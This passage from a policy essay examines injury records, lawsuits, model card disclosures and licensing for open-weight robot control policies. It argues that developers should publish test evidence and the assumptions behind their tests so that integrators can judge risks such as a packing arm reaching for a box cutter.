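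*Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) analysed 369 accidents that South Korea recorded from 2009 to 2019. *Safety of interactive robotics* (Malm, Viitaniemi and colleagues, 2010) found 25 severe accidents in Finnish databases, and in most of them a person was crushed against a rigid object.

Editors at the AI Incident Database, which a non-profit group runs, collect mainly news reports and record who allegedly developed and deployed each system. One entry concerns a contractor who was helping to set up a robot at a Volkswagen plant in Germany in 2015 when it crushed him against a metal plate. The database is useful for finding cases, but it depends on what journalists notice, so nobody can calculate an injury rate from it.

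None of the other sources gives a reliable rate either. Robot claims in Ohio fell by 51% over the twenty years, and Suresh and colleagues suggest that better safety standards may be part of the reason. But they lacked reliable employee counts, and the state scheme leaves out most very large employers, which tend to insure themselves.

### Repairs, jams and unexpected restarts

| Study | Cases | What people were doing |
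|---|---|---|
| Layne | 41 deaths | Maintenance in at least 24 (59%) |
| Lee and colleagues | 369 accidents | Maintenance 43%, installation or preparation 11%, operation 46% |
| Suresh and colleagues | 1,076 claims | Task not coded; robot without power in at least 19% |

Layne's figure is a minimum because many descriptions are short. Of the 17 deaths whose descriptions gave the type of maintenance, 12 involved clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. In 32 of the 41 deaths, the robot struck the person while moving under its own power.

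The 46% for operation in South Korea is misleading on its own because, as Lee and colleagues explain, these accidents happened during irregular jobs, such as removing a foreign object without stopping the robot properly. Similarly, *An accident study in process control using the EPICEA database*, a French article, cites earlier research on automated machinery in which only 16% of accidents happened in normal production.

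Most of the robots in Layne's study appear to have been traditional industrial robots, which usually run behind fences, so people were rarely within reach unless something had gone wrong. The study therefore does not show that robots are safe during normal production. In the packing cell, two workers are within reach all shift, so a much larger share of injuries could occur while the arm is packing normally.

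The old pattern could also get worse. Many of the recorded deaths happened during jobs like clearing faults, which would be routine here. At the integrator's failure rate of 3%, a shift of 2,000 boxes would produce about 60 failures, and a worker may reach in to clear each one.

*FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*, by Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues, describes a 2015 death at a water-bottling company. A driverless forklift stopped and sounded an alarm because its sensors detected an obstruction. Investigators believe that a worker bent under the raised forks to pull away a piece of plastic without pressing the emergency stop. Once the plastic was gone, the forklift restarted automatically, and the forks came down on him. A robot arm controlled by a learned policy could restart in much the same way. When a packer frees a jammed item, the camera image looks normal again, and the policy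 may move the arm towards the packer's hand unless something else holds the arm still.

### Whose omission investigators name

After the forklift death, investigators from Washington State made three recommendations, all to employers. They said employers should include the manufacturer's safety requirements in their written procedures, train workers on the hazards, and check that workers follow the rules. The manufacturer had specified an emergency stop before anyone removed an obstacle, so there is a good case that the workplace failed to apply a known precaution.

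The recommendations don't address whether the forklift should have restarted by itself. Requiring someone to press a reset button outside the danger area would have protected a worker who forgot the emergency stop. Under ISO 12100's order of priorities, a designer should consider such a reset before relying on training. In fairness to the investigators, an employer can change its procedures within a week, whereas a manufacturer's redesign would take longer to reach machines already in use.

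In the case CDC described in 1985, the investigators faulted both the surroundings and people's awareness of the danger. The barrier probably prevented accidental entry better than deliberate entry, and nobody seemed to have recognised that the robot could trap a person against a fixed pole. Integrators now typically decide where to put poles and barriers.

In the South Korean study, Lee and colleagues classify the direct cause of 237 accidents (64%) as unsafe behaviour, including 148 in which someone entered a dangerous place or touched a dangerous part. They attribute the other 132 to unsafe conditions. But they trace much of the unsafe behaviour to heavy workloads, tight deadlines and poor procedures, which are largely the employer's responsibility.

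These percentages depend heavily on the method. The scheme sorts root causes into personal factors and job or system factors, with no separate heading for a robot maker or software supplier. It counts reaching towards a moving arm as unsafe behaviour, even if nobody could have predicted how the arm moved. Lee and colleagues also examined three companies' robot risk assessments. One listed 27 hazards, of which 21 were mechanical, four electrical and two ergonomic. Lee and colleagues recommend adding psychological and organisational factors, software integration and cybersecurity.

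A record's purpose also affects which parties it identifies as responsible. OSHA's files mostly concern what employers did, and people filing no-fault workers' compensation claims have little reason to say who caused the injury. In the Ohio data, temporary staffing agencies, which are easily overlooked as employers, accounted for 114 claims, 98 of them from people working in manufacturing. A packer from an agency would have two employers, and possibly neither would have explained what the robot arm does when it fails.

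The records are therefore good evidence that employers and workers often omit precautions. Few investigators were looking for similar omissions by robot makers, integrators and developers, so the records are poor evidence that those are rare.

### Recent lawsuits and incidents

Injured people often sue companies that such records omit. KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026) reports that Trudy Perez, a parking attendant who was 73 at the time, has sued Starship Technologies over an accident in an Arizona State University car park in autumn 2023. Her suit alleges that a delivery robot crossed in front of her, then reversed and knocked her down as she walked behind it. According to *Delivery robot disaster* (Weiss, 2026), she says she suffered a spinal fracture, and the suit claims "severe and permanent injuries". The police report records a cut on her arm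 and states that the robot drove away, then reversed a second time. Starship gave video from the robot to the police.

The published accounts don't explain why the robot reversed. Its navigation software could have commanded the move, a sensor could have failed, or a remote operator could have intervened. A lawyer told KYMA that Arizona requires a person to monitor such robots. Perez can sue without knowing which of these happened, because Starship develops and operates its robots. Someone hurt in the packing cell would have to work out which of several firms to sue.

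A Starship robot was also involved in an accident in Tallinn on 26 October 2026. The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, an entry in an online register, reports that the robot crossed on a red light and a city bus braked sharply before hitting it (also covered in Wilkins, 2026, *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries*). Standing passengers fell, and the transport company said up to nine were hurt. Starship said the robot had misread the signal because of night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the way the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up.

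This public explanation of a perception error is unusually specific, but it came from the company under investigation, which held the data. The transport company alleged that the robot left before the police arrived, while Starship said its telemetry showed the robot waiting beside the road for several minutes. An outsider would need the raw data to settle the dispute.

A single claim can also involve more than one company. *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company* (Cortright, 2026) reports that a New Jersey cyclist plans to sue Uber and an autonomous vehicle company, alleging that a robot struck him.

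Factory cases more often concern maintenance. Peter Hinterdobler, a robotics technician, sued Tesla and the robot maker FANUC for $51 million over a 2023 accident at Tesla's factory in Fremont, California. He alleges that an arm swung loose and knocked him unconscious while he was helping to dismantle it. Wanda Holbrook, a maintenance technician, died at a Michigan car-parts plant in 2015. Her husband sued several companies that had supplied robots or other parts of the line, alleging that a robot had entered the section where she was working although it should not have been able to.

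The most detailed public allegations about humanoids don't involve an injury. They come from Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the American company Figure AI, who sued the company in November 2025. He alleges that Figure dismissed him after he warned that its robots were strong enough to fracture a skull. He also alleges that the company weakened a safety plan it had shown to investors, and that a malfunctioning robot cut a gash about six millimetres deep in a steel refrigerator door. Figure denied the allegations and said it had dismissed him for poor performance.

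If the refrigerator incident happened as Gruendel describes it, no injury dataset would include it because nobody was hurt, even though it would be valuable evidence of the harm the robot could do to a person. None of these cases has a known connection to an open robot policy, and several involve hardware or proprietary software.

### Why the absence of a traced injury proves little

All the main injury datasets end before OpenVLA came out in June 2024, so they include no accidents involving it or any later model. Similar studies of current injuries may take years to appear. Layne's paper and the Ohio study were each published more than five years after the last case or claim they covered. At that pace, an analysis of this year's injuries would be published in about 2032.

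Few robots have run open policies near people for long, and fatal accidents are rare even with ordinary robots. As a rough illustration, if an average of 150,000 industrial robots were at work in the United States during the 26 years Layne studied, the 41 deaths would amount to about one a year for every 100,000 robots. At that rate, 5,000 robots running open policies for a year would be expected to cause 0.05 deaths. At ten times that rate, the expected number would be 0.5, and the chance of seeing no deaths would still be about 61%. Minor injuries are much more common, so they could reveal a problem sooner, but only if someone recorded what software the robot was running.

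Suppose the packer's accident happens in Ohio. If a surgeon repairs the tendon without admitting the packer to hospital, the employer doesn't have to send OSHA a severe injury report, but it must complete an injury form for its own files and name the object that directly harmed the worker. The employer would naturally write "box cutter". The compensation claim would describe the accident in one to three sentences and probably classify the injury as an open wound. If nobody wrote "robot" or a similar word, a keyword search would miss the claim.

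A claim that mentions the robot may still lack basic facts. In 55% of the Ohio claims, reviewers couldn't tell whether the robot was in a cage, and in 33% they couldn't tell whether it had power. They classed 76% of the claims as collaborative but inferred this from short descriptions of the work, so it doesn't mean three-quarters of the machines were cobots. Sanders and colleagues likewise call for more structured and detailed accounts in OSHA's severe injury reports.

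The census Layne used also removes proprietary information, including brand names, from its descriptions. Even if a local investigator established that an arm was running π0.5, a researcher searching the national file would not see that name.

More detailed records would solve only part of this problem. In 2023 the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which runs the census, was considering separate codes for robots. Suresh and colleagues suggest that injury reports could include the robot's model number. Both changes would make accidents easier to find and help reveal faults in a particular model of arm. But two arms with the same model number can run different policies, or one can run a policy while the other follows a fixed script. If fine-tuned versions of the same open weights injured people in five warehouses using five makes of arm, these records would not connect the accidents to the shared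 weights.

### What an investigator would need

To explain the packer's injury, an investigator would first have to identify the executable policy that was running at the time. That requires something like the manifest of weights and settings that Tai proposed, and the fine-tuning history. The warehouse company would have to save both before anyone installed an update or restarted the computer.

The investigator would also need the camera images, joint readings and instruction from the moments before the injury, the actions the model produced, and the commands that reached the motors. If the model's output specified a slow movement and the arm made a fast one, the fault is probably in the controller or in the conversion of the output into motor commands. If the output directed the arm toward the cutter, the investigator should look more closely at the model's training. A separate log from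 the safety controller would show whether the scanner detected the packer and whether anyone had changed the safety limits.

With open weights, an investigator can run the recorded inputs through the same weights without asking the developer for access. If the log includes the random numbers that started the calculation, the rerun should closely reproduce the original output. Otherwise, the investigator could run the model a thousand times on the same input and count how often its output directs the robot toward the cutter.

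This method works only for decisions based on the recorded pictures. Once a rerun produces a different movement, the later pictures no longer match what the cameras would have recorded. The investigator would then need a simulator or a copy of the cell to find out how the movement would have ended.

The EU's recording rule for self-evolving safety software doesn't cover the packing policy. An integrator may well keep logs to improve packing performance but could delete them after a few days to save space.

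### Reporting duties in aviation and automated driving

Aviation investigators start with far more information. Airliners carry flight recorders, and their operators keep records of parts and modifications. In the United States, an operator must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of an accident and of certain serious incidents, including some in which nobody was hurt. The holder of an aircraft's design approval must also report specified failures and defects to the Federal Aviation Administration, normally within 24 hours of finding that one occurred.

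Aircraft manufacturers must do some of the reporting themselves rather than leave it all to the airlines, but developers of open robot policies have no comparable duty. A manufacturer also remains involved for as long as its design is in service and often helps investigators interpret the data. US law bars the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in damages suits, which gives the parties less reason to withhold information. In robot cases, much of the evidence comes out through damages suits, and a settlement can keep it private.

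Automated driving is a closer comparison because its software changes often. A National Highway Traffic Safety Administration order, issued in 2021 and revised in 2025, requires named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes. They must report serious ones within five days. The form has separate fields for the versions of the system, its hardware and its software, so the regulator can check whether several crashes involved the same release. But companies can ask to keep the version confidential, and many public entries omit it.

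Copying that order for robots would not be straightforward. Many of the companies it covers can retrieve data from their vehicles remotely and tell which software version each one runs. The developer of an open policy can do neither. The warehouse company would know that someone had been hurt, but would need the integrator's records to find out which weights produced the movement. A report would therefore reach the original developer only if both firms had kept track of where the weights came from.

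## What developers publish with the weights today

An integrator that wants to know where a model's weights came from and how the model tends to fail has to start with what the developer published with them. For the most popular open robot policies, this material is usually enough to get an arm moving, but it is much less useful for judging how the arm might injure a worker's hand.

### Four releases side by side

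NVIDIA spreads the documentation for GR00T N1.6 over several short files. Two of them, *Explainability* and *Safety & Security*, deal with risk. In July the company released a version of GR00T N1.7 that moves apples onto a plate, with a model card titled *GR00T-N1.7-ApplePnP-V1* (2026). Physical Intelligence describes π0 and π0.5 on the front page of its repository, *openpi*. Hugging Face distributes its own copy of π0.5 through LeRobot, its robot learning library, and wrote a separate model card for that copy.

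| | GR00T N1.6, two risk files | GR00T N1.7 apple model | openpi | LeRobot's π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots tested | Not named | Unitree G1 humanoid | ALOHA and a Franka arm | Not named |
| Number of attempts | None | None | None | None |
| Harmful events | Collisions named as a measure, no figures | None | None | None |
| Known weaknesses | Changing surroundings and lighting | None | Sensitive to robot set-up | Parts of the original model missing |
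| Uses excluded | Those that require functional safety | None | None | None |
| Normalisation | Separate statistics file | Exported processing modules | Statistics for each robot | A step in the example code, no values |
| Licence | NSCL V1 (NVIDIA's own) | NVIDIA Open Model Agreement | Apache 2.0 | Gemma terms in December 2025 |
| Contact for defects | None | Link for reporting quality and risk | GitHub issues | None |

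NVIDIA trained the apple model on 402 demonstrations and evaluated it on a physical robot, but the model card gives neither the number of attempts nor the success rate. Physical Intelligence comes closest to naming test sites. Its 2025 announcement included videos of its models running at universities including Montreal, Washington and KAIST in South Korea. The videos show that the models can work in unfamiliar rooms, but not how often they fail there. The developers' research papers contain many more results, which a careful integrator would read, but these mostly concern task success.

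NVIDIA's *Explainability* file lists four measures of performance: the success rate, a smooth path, a natural-looking path and whether the robot avoids hitting other objects. The last is the closest the file comes to reporting harm. NVIDIA presumably checked for collisions, but the file has no figures for any of the four measures. NVIDIA also answers "Yes" to the question whether the model met prescribed quality standards, without naming a standard.

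LeRobot's card offers the least guidance of the four. Its only statement of intended use is that π0.5 is a base model to fine-tune for a specific purpose. The page showed 21,342 downloads in a month and 328 fine-tuned versions, so many people may have started from it without opening Physical Intelligence's own documentation.

### The GR00T disclaimer

In both risk files, NVIDIA warns that it has neither tested the model nor intended it for "mission critical applications that require functional safety". Anyone who uses it in such an application does so at their own risk, and has to add whatever guardrails or safety mechanisms are necessary. (How far a warning like this protects a developer in court is a separate matter.)

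It is unclear whether the disclaimer excludes the packing cell. On a narrow reading it doesn't, because the scanner and the robot's speed limits perform the safety functions, and the policy only packs. On a broad reading, any arm within reach of workers is an application that requires functional safety, so the disclaimer rules out much of the factory work that makes these models commercially interesting. The narrow reading fits the text better, since telling users to add safety mechanisms would be odd if NVIDIA wanted them to avoid such applications altogether. But on that reading, nobody has addressed the risk of the arm picking up the box cutter. The scanner would not prevent this, and NVIDIA has not tested whether the policy would.

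NVIDIA makes a functional safety platform, Halos, but provides an application note on using it in safety work only to customers who sign a non-disclosure agreement. Keeping the safety platform separate from the robot policy is good engineering. However, because the note is about the computing platform, customers who sign would probably still not learn how GR00T behaves around hazards such as knives.

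The weaknesses that NVIDIA lists for GR00T N1.6 need interpretation too. The first is "underperformance" where the robot's surroundings or the lighting vary a lot, and NVIDIA suggests adding moving obstacles to the training data and fine-tuning. This could be a warning about people, since a packer's forearm is a moving obstacle, but an integrator might just as easily take it to mean that the robot will pack fewer boxes.

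### What "ready" means

In NVIDIA's announcement of GR00T N1.7, "factory-floor ready" mainly means that a factory has permission to use the model, although the phrase sounds like a claim about testing. NVIDIA explains it there by the commercial licence, which allows production use. In *EARLY ACCESS*, a forum post about the same release, NVIDIA likewise tells people who had been trying out GR00T in research that the new version "removes the licensing barrier" to deployment.

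Calling a model ready for commercial use has little to do with its safety, as another NVIDIA card shows. *GR00T-N1.6-Rheo-PickNPlaceTray* (2026) describes a model that moves a sterilised box from a shelf to a cart in simulations of hospital work. NVIDIA calls the model ready for commercial use but says on the same page that it is not intended for real clinical deployment. Both statements can be true, because a company might sell simulations. The clinical exclusion is much clearer than the one for functional safety, since any hospital can tell that it applies.

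NVIDIA tells N1.6 users that N1.7 is a "drop-in swap", meaning they can point the software at the new weights and keep their existing settings. But N1.7 contains a different vision-language model and was trained on different data, including 20,854 hours of first-person video. If the packing cell ran N1.6, this one-line change would replace the policy that the integrator had tested, and nothing in the instructions would prompt anyone to repeat the trials.

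Xiaomi (2026) similarly introduced Xiaomi-Robotics-1 in July as a "ready-to-use" model with over 100,000 hours of training data. In Fan and colleagues' benchmark, the model broke a rule in about half of its kitchen attempts. A buyer would surely want to see that result alongside the "ready-to-use" claim, even if some of the rules only concerned nudged objects.

### Good settings, thin tests

Developers document normalisation far better than harm because a robot with the wrong settings doesn't work. Physical Intelligence's *Normalization statistics* lists statistics for nine robot set-ups. It also defines every number in an action, including the gripper position, where 0 is open and 1 is closed.

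The document lists the Franka arm in two set-ups. In one, the model outputs joint angles at 20 control steps a second, and in the other, called DROID, it outputs joint velocities at 15. This detail matters for safety because an integrator who confused the two would send the arm a speed when it needs a position, or the reverse. Listing the outputs for each set-up makes that mistake easy to avoid.

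Integrators who fine-tune π0 can reuse the original normalisation statistics or compute new ones, and Physical Intelligence recommends trying both and keeping whichever works better for the task. The two versions may well move the robot at different speeds or along different paths, which the recommended comparison wouldn't reveal. If a joint hardly moves in the training data, its range in the statistics file can become so small that normalisation produces huge values. The repository's troubleshooting advice allows users to edit the file by hand to fix this training problem, but it doesn't mention that the edited numbers will later help determine how a physical arm moves.

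The example tests that come with these models are small. LeRobot's card includes a command that records ten evaluation episodes. Even if nothing dangerous happened in any of them, the true rate of harm could be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. In *Develop Humanoid Robot Policies End-to-End*, a 2026 tutorial, NVIDIA shows the output of a single simulated episode, with a success rate of 100%. NVIDIA calls this a quick smoke test and recommends 100 or 1,000 episodes for a proper estimate. The only other measure in the output is how often the robot moved the object. Simulators already compute contacts between objects, so adding a collision count would probably take little work, and developers who copied the tutorial would then get one by default.

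### Who discloses more

Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, has published more about its policy, MolmoAct 2, than the other developers have about theirs. It released the fine-tuning scripts, every dataset it used in training and the recordings of all its evaluation runs. An outsider could count near misses in the recordings that Ai2 never looked for, and the packing cell's integrator could search the training data for scenes with blades. Either job could take weeks, but neither is possible for most other open policies.

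Ai2 also describes the checkpoint as a basis for further fine-tuning rather than a ready-to-run policy. In the model and hardware safety section of *MolmoAct2 Pretrain*, which covers an earlier training stage of the same model, Ai2 warns that behaviour may vary from one robot body to another.

Some of the frankest documentation comes from small publishers. The person who fine-tuned *GR00T N1.7* for a pair of YAM arms states that there are no closed-loop or real-robot results, tells users to expect little beyond three families of tasks, and advises them to pin the exact version. The model was downloaded 139 times in a month. However, the uploader keeps the full incident log from training in a private repository.

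Older academic releases came with less. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted at MIT, lists "None" for *OpenVLA* under safety evaluations, guardrails, usage restrictions and outside adversarial testing. That was fairly normal for a research model in 2024. Since then, companies have started offering such models for production.

### A score for industrial readiness

These few releases might be unrepresentative. The broadest comparison so far is *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026). Two of its three authors work at Siemens, which sells factory automation. The paper draws eleven requirements for industrial use from the literature and breaks them down into 149 criteria, which cover both what a model can do and the support around it. It then scores each of 324 object-handling models on all of them.

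Kube and colleagues used a language model to help with the scoring because there were too many decisions to make by hand, and they checked its performance against experts' judgements. They describe the scoring as conservative. Even the best models met only a fraction of the criteria, and they typically did well on only one or two requirements. The researchers conclude that progress towards industrial use depends less on further benchmark successes than on building safety, real-time operation and affordable integration into auditable systems.

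The main result would hold despite a good deal of scoring error. If the language model got 5% of decisions wrong, about seven criteria per model would be affected. That could easily reorder models with similar scores, but a model that met nearly every criterion would still have a high score. Systematic error is more worrying. A conservative scorer presumably gives no credit for undocumented work, so a low score may reflect poor documentation rather than a poor model. For an integrator, this difference matters less than it seems, because an unpublished test can't go into the integrator's technical file.

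Kube and colleagues also chose models by their abilities, whether or not the weights are open. Their result therefore describes the whole field and doesn't show that open policies are less ready for industry than closed ones.

### What 500 popular cards contain

In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. Of these, 498 had a model card and 376 (75.2%) had fields about safety. Only 106 (21.2%) had an acceptable use policy, which lists the uses the developer forbids.

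The 75.2% figure is less reassuring than it looks. Chae and colleagues searched the cards for keywords from a US government list of generative AI risks, and the most common topics were information security (288 models); chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (256); and bias (183). A keyword search can't distinguish a test result from a disclaimer, but on reading further, they found that safety sections often warn of harmful output without describing a test or an observed failure.

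The 500 probably include few if any robot policies, so the figures apply to robots only by analogy. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how much a card dealt with governance, whereas the identity of the developer mattered a lot. Judging by the YAM fine-tune and LeRobot's π0.5, the same seems to be true of robot policies. An integrator can't assume that a popular model has a thorough card, or that complaints from thousands of users will eventually lead to one.

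Chae and colleagues also criticise developers for leaving out a model's ancestry, meaning the earlier models that shaped its behaviour. NVIDIA does rather well here. The apple model's card names its base model, the vision-language model inside it, and the Qwen3-VL architecture on which that vision-language model builds. An investigator who had only the apple model could trace most of its ancestry from the card.

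### Why an open licence can't keep a model away from people

About 61% of the 500 models had permissive licences, most often Apache 2.0. Such a licence allows use for any purpose. Its conditions apply mainly to people who redistribute the work, who must, for example, include a copy of the licence and state which files they changed.

Suppose the developer of the packing policy releases it under Apache 2.0 and writes in the model card that nobody should run it within reach of people. The integrator installs it beside two workers anyway. The integrator has ignored a warning but has not broken the licence, because the licence does not require users to follow the model card. Chae and colleagues argue that the licence's broad grant of rights leaves no legal room for limits on use and tends to override a separate usage policy that imposes them.

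The developer could write the limit into the licence itself, but the licence would then no longer be open source, because the accepted definition forbids discrimination against fields of use. In the EU, a university that did this to keep people safe might lose the open-source exclusion from product liability.

A use policy separate from the licence normally binds only users who have agreed to it, and American courts have been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to. Copyright may not cover weights, since no human wrote the numbers. If it doesn't, a developer may have little to enforce under a licence that rests on copyright. A developer that can't see who runs its model will also rarely learn that someone has broken the rules.

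Custom licences can set some conditions on how a model is used. NVIDIA (2026) states at the top of its Open Model Agreement that anyone who uses the model agrees to be bound, which gives the company a basis for adding conditions. However, the agreement's stated purpose is permissive use, and it confirms that the models can be used commercially. Meta's Llama licence and the "responsible AI" licences prohibit certain uses. A robot developer could write a similar licence that requires, for example, a safety-rated stop wherever people work within the robot's reach.

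Users often struggle to find out which licence applies. NVIDIA describes GR00T 1.7 as released under Apache 2.0, but a Hugging Face user, hrayo712, pointed out in *License not Apache 2.0 ?* that the model card listed NVIDIA's own licence, and asked which was right. Another user, hongjianfan, wrote in *Open source License info* that they wanted to show a fine-tuned SmolVLA at a conference but couldn't find a licence in the model card. The licence for the π0.5 weights has also been unclear. Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source projects, lists the openpi repository under Apache 2.0, while an earlier version of LeRobot's *π₀.₅ (Pi05)* gave the licence as Gemma, the terms for Google's open models, which prohibit certain uses. Two integrators could therefore download the same model from different places and believe that different rules applied.

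The Apache 2.0 license makes it hard for a developer to forbid the use of a robot control policy near people, but it doesn't stop the developer from publishing what it knows about the policy, including any test results.

### The developers' side

Physical Intelligence called π0 an "experiment" and never presented it as a finished product. It warned that the ready-made checkpoints might not work on other people's robots. It also disclosed that one of them, the faster version, may follow instructions less well, which matters in a packing cell. A reader of the company's page would be unlikely to conclude that it had validated the model for a warehouse.

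Developers also have good reason not to claim more, because they can't know which robot cell their model will end up in. Stating in a model card that a policy is safe near people would be worse than saying nothing, since some integrators would believe it. NVIDIA makes this point in the apple model's card, where it tells developers to test both single components and the whole system with data from their own use before they deploy anything.

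Academic publishing does little to change these habits. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has asked authors what safeguards they put in place when releasing models with a high risk of misuse, such as language models and image generators. Authors can answer "not applicable" if their work poses no such risk. That answer is defensible for a robot policy, because the question asks only about misuse, and an arm that picks up a cutter by accident isn't being misused. Authors can therefore complete the form without considering accidents.

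The description "research artefact" was fair for π0 in February 2025, but it fits poorly when a developer advertises its model for production. Other firms also turn research models into products. In *NWO Robotics API*, for example, Pater offers a production platform built on Xiaomi-Robotics-0 and promises to close "critical gaps" between the research model and a system ready for use. Buyers of this service depend on documentation that Xiaomi wrote for a different audience.

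The argument that only the integrator knows how the model will be used is much weaker for what the developer has already seen than for predictions about a particular robot work cell. NVIDIA must know roughly how many times it ran the apple model on the G1, and the people in the room would have noticed if the robot had hit something. The company could publish the number of runs and whether the robot hit anything without knowing who would download the weights.

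## What evidence developers should release, and the case for requiring it

A developer could easily publish its run counts, but that doesn't mean it owes them to anyone. The case for a duty goes roughly like this:

1. The developer knows things about the training data and the policy's failures that nobody else can cheaply find out.
2. Some of that knowledge stays useful after someone fine-tunes the weights and puts them on another robot.
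3. Publishing it once costs less than leaving many integrators to find it out separately.
4. Anyone who supplies something that can injure people should pass on what they know about how, if that is cheap to do.
5. So the developer owes integrators evidence, though not a validation of every application.

The first premise is true of training data, since an integrator can't look for scenes with blades in recordings it doesn't have. It is less obvious for failures, because anyone with the weights and a robot can run the policy and watch for them, but few integrators will run it as often as the developer did. If the arm lunges sideways once in 500 attempts on average, a developer that has run 5,000 attempts has probably seen about ten lunges, and its engineers may have learned to stand back. An integrator that runs 100 attempts has only an 18% chance of seeing at least one.

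The developer may never have looked for harmful movements, though, and a duty to publish only what it knows would give it a reason not to look. The duty therefore has to include some testing, at least for companies that promote their models for production use.

As for the second premise, an integrator that fine-tunes a model can no longer rely on the developer's failure rates. But a description of the training data is still true of the published weights, and the integrator can test its own version for any failure the developer saw.

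The third premise depends on how many people use the model. If a write-up takes $c$ hours and saves each of $n$ integrators $s$ hours, it saves time overall when $ns > c$. With 120 hours of writing and 20 hours saved per integrator, seven integrators are enough. A university model with two users would not reach that number, which is one reason to ask less of universities.

The fourth premise applies even to developers who gave the weights away, though some will reject it for that reason. Someone who gives away a ladder with a cracked rung should still mention the crack, even if they needn't repair it. EU law already has a similar rule for robot makers, who supply instructions for safe assembly with their declaration of incorporation.

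### Control before and after release

*Responsibility follows control* (Buytaert, 2026) argues that responsibility should depend on control rather than knowledge, so whoever controlled a choice should answer for it. Buytaert founded Drupal, an open-source system for building websites, and writes about open-weight models in general rather than robots. Under his approach, model developers would answer for training, testing, documentation and release. Repositories would answer for what they display about a model's origin and how they check files. Product builders would answer for what the finished system can do and which actions need a person's approval, and users would answer for deliberate misuse.

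In the packing cell, the principle of control puts most of the responsibility on the integrator, who chose the gripper and put the arm beside two workers. The integrator could also have refused to use a badly documented model. This seems right but incomplete, because an integrator who knows nothing about the model's failures has little control over them. Only the developer decides whether to record what happens in its tests and publish the records. The principle therefore also supports a duty on developers to publish evidence at release, and Buytaert holds model creators responsible for testing and release decisions.

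It gives less guidance about what happens after release. Buytaert accepts that a developer loses most of its control once the weights are public. If responsibility depended only on control, the developer would then have almost no responsibility. But the developer still controls its download page, the next version and how it handles incoming reports. If three integrators separately tell the developer that their robot arms reach for blades, it may be the only party that knows about all three cases.

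Drupal's security team shows how a developer could handle such reports. It accepts them privately, keeps the problem secret while someone prepares a fix, then publishes an advisory and tells site owners to upgrade. Secrecy makes sense for a flaw that an attacker could exploit, but a robot arm that grabs cutters can hurt people whether or not anyone knows about the flaw. The developer should therefore warn users at once and suggest a precaution, such as clearing blades off the table, even if corrected weights are months away.

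### Components built on assumptions

Car-part suppliers have a similar problem when they design a part, such as a motor controller, before they know which cars will contain it. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, lets them develop it as a "safety element out of context".

Intertek, a testing company that also sells advice on these elements, describes the procedure in *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026). The supplier makes assumptions about the vehicle, the hazards that could arise and what the vehicle's other safety mechanisms will do. It derives safety requirements from these assumptions and tests the part against those requirements. It then writes a safety manual, which the *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical industry association, defines as a description of the constraints and required activities for integrating or using the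 part. The carmaker has to check that the assumptions hold in its vehicle and validate the vehicle as a whole. If the vehicle violates an assumption, the supplier's safety argument no longer applies.

*Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*, by Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues, defines a contract as a pair $\langle A, G \rangle$, in which the component offers guarantee $G$ if assumption $A$ is true of its surroundings. A strong contract covers properties that must hold wherever the component is used as intended, while a weak contract, $\langle B, H \rangle$, covers behaviour that holds only in some of those places. Their example is software that moves a lifting arm to a preset position and is reused in two construction machines. The accuracy of an algorithm may depend on the machine's physical properties, so it would belong in a weak contract.

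A policy developer could sort its documentation the same way. Its strong assumptions would be that the robot must accept joint velocities 15 times a second and that 0 means an open gripper, because test results mean little if these are false. A weak contract would state the collision rate, along with the gripper and camera positions used to measure it.

A chip maker can often guarantee what its chip will do when the stated assumptions hold, but the developer of an open robot policy can only report what the policy did in a number of trials. An integrator who satisfies every assumption therefore has reason to expect similar behaviour, but no guarantee of it. The useful part of the car industry's procedure is the explicit list of assumptions that somebody downstream has to check, and a policy that performs no safety function doesn't need the rest.

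This division of labour causes trouble even in the car industry. *Safety Element out of Context* (2012) describes problems in distributing safety work among carmakers, their direct suppliers and semiconductor firms. Intertek reports that most integration problems come from violating assumptions stated in the safety manual, rather than from technical failures. Carmakers and their suppliers have contracts with one another and employ safety engineers, so people who download weights anonymously will surely do worse. Software should therefore check the assumptions automatically wherever it can.

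*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) found that the standard did not address the characteristics specific to machine learning. It recommended using machine learning only in individual components, because most system safety techniques can't be applied to an end-to-end design. A VLA that turns images into joint targets is close to end-to-end. That is a good reason not to treat one as a safety element, but it is no reason to withhold the assumptions behind its tests.

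### False assurance and stale results

In *Safety of Software-Intensive Systems from First Principles*, written for the software company Codethink, Albertella and Sherwood (2021) reject the out-of-context approach for complex software. They argue that nobody can establish what "safe" means for a component without considering the system around it. If a supplier declares its safety measures sufficient for an imagined system, the people who build the real one may skip their own analysis.

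This is a serious objection to the evidence package too. An integrator in a hurry could easily mistake a page of collision rates for a safety certificate. Chae and colleagues discuss a related worry, "safetywashing", in which a company publishes safety metrics that do little to make anyone safer. A developer could also run ten sets of trials and publish only the best set.

Albertella and Sherwood want suppliers to describe the context they considered, including any factor they ignored entirely, and to give users tests and scripts. A developer can follow this advice by publishing what it observed without judging whether the model is safe. "Nobody stood within reach of the arm in any trial" is much harder to mistake for a certificate than "tested for safety". To limit selective reporting, the developer should count every attempt on the released checkpoint, including those that an evaluator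 stopped, and publish the logs so that others can check the count.

They also argue that suppliers must re-evaluate their promises whenever software changes, since altering a single line can completely change what it does. Most integrators fine-tune the model, so the developer's figures are out of date before most robot cells start operating. The tests behind those figures remain useful, because an integrator can rerun the same scenes with its own weights and compare the results. It could not do this if the developer had published only a percentage.

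### The safety case in UL 4600

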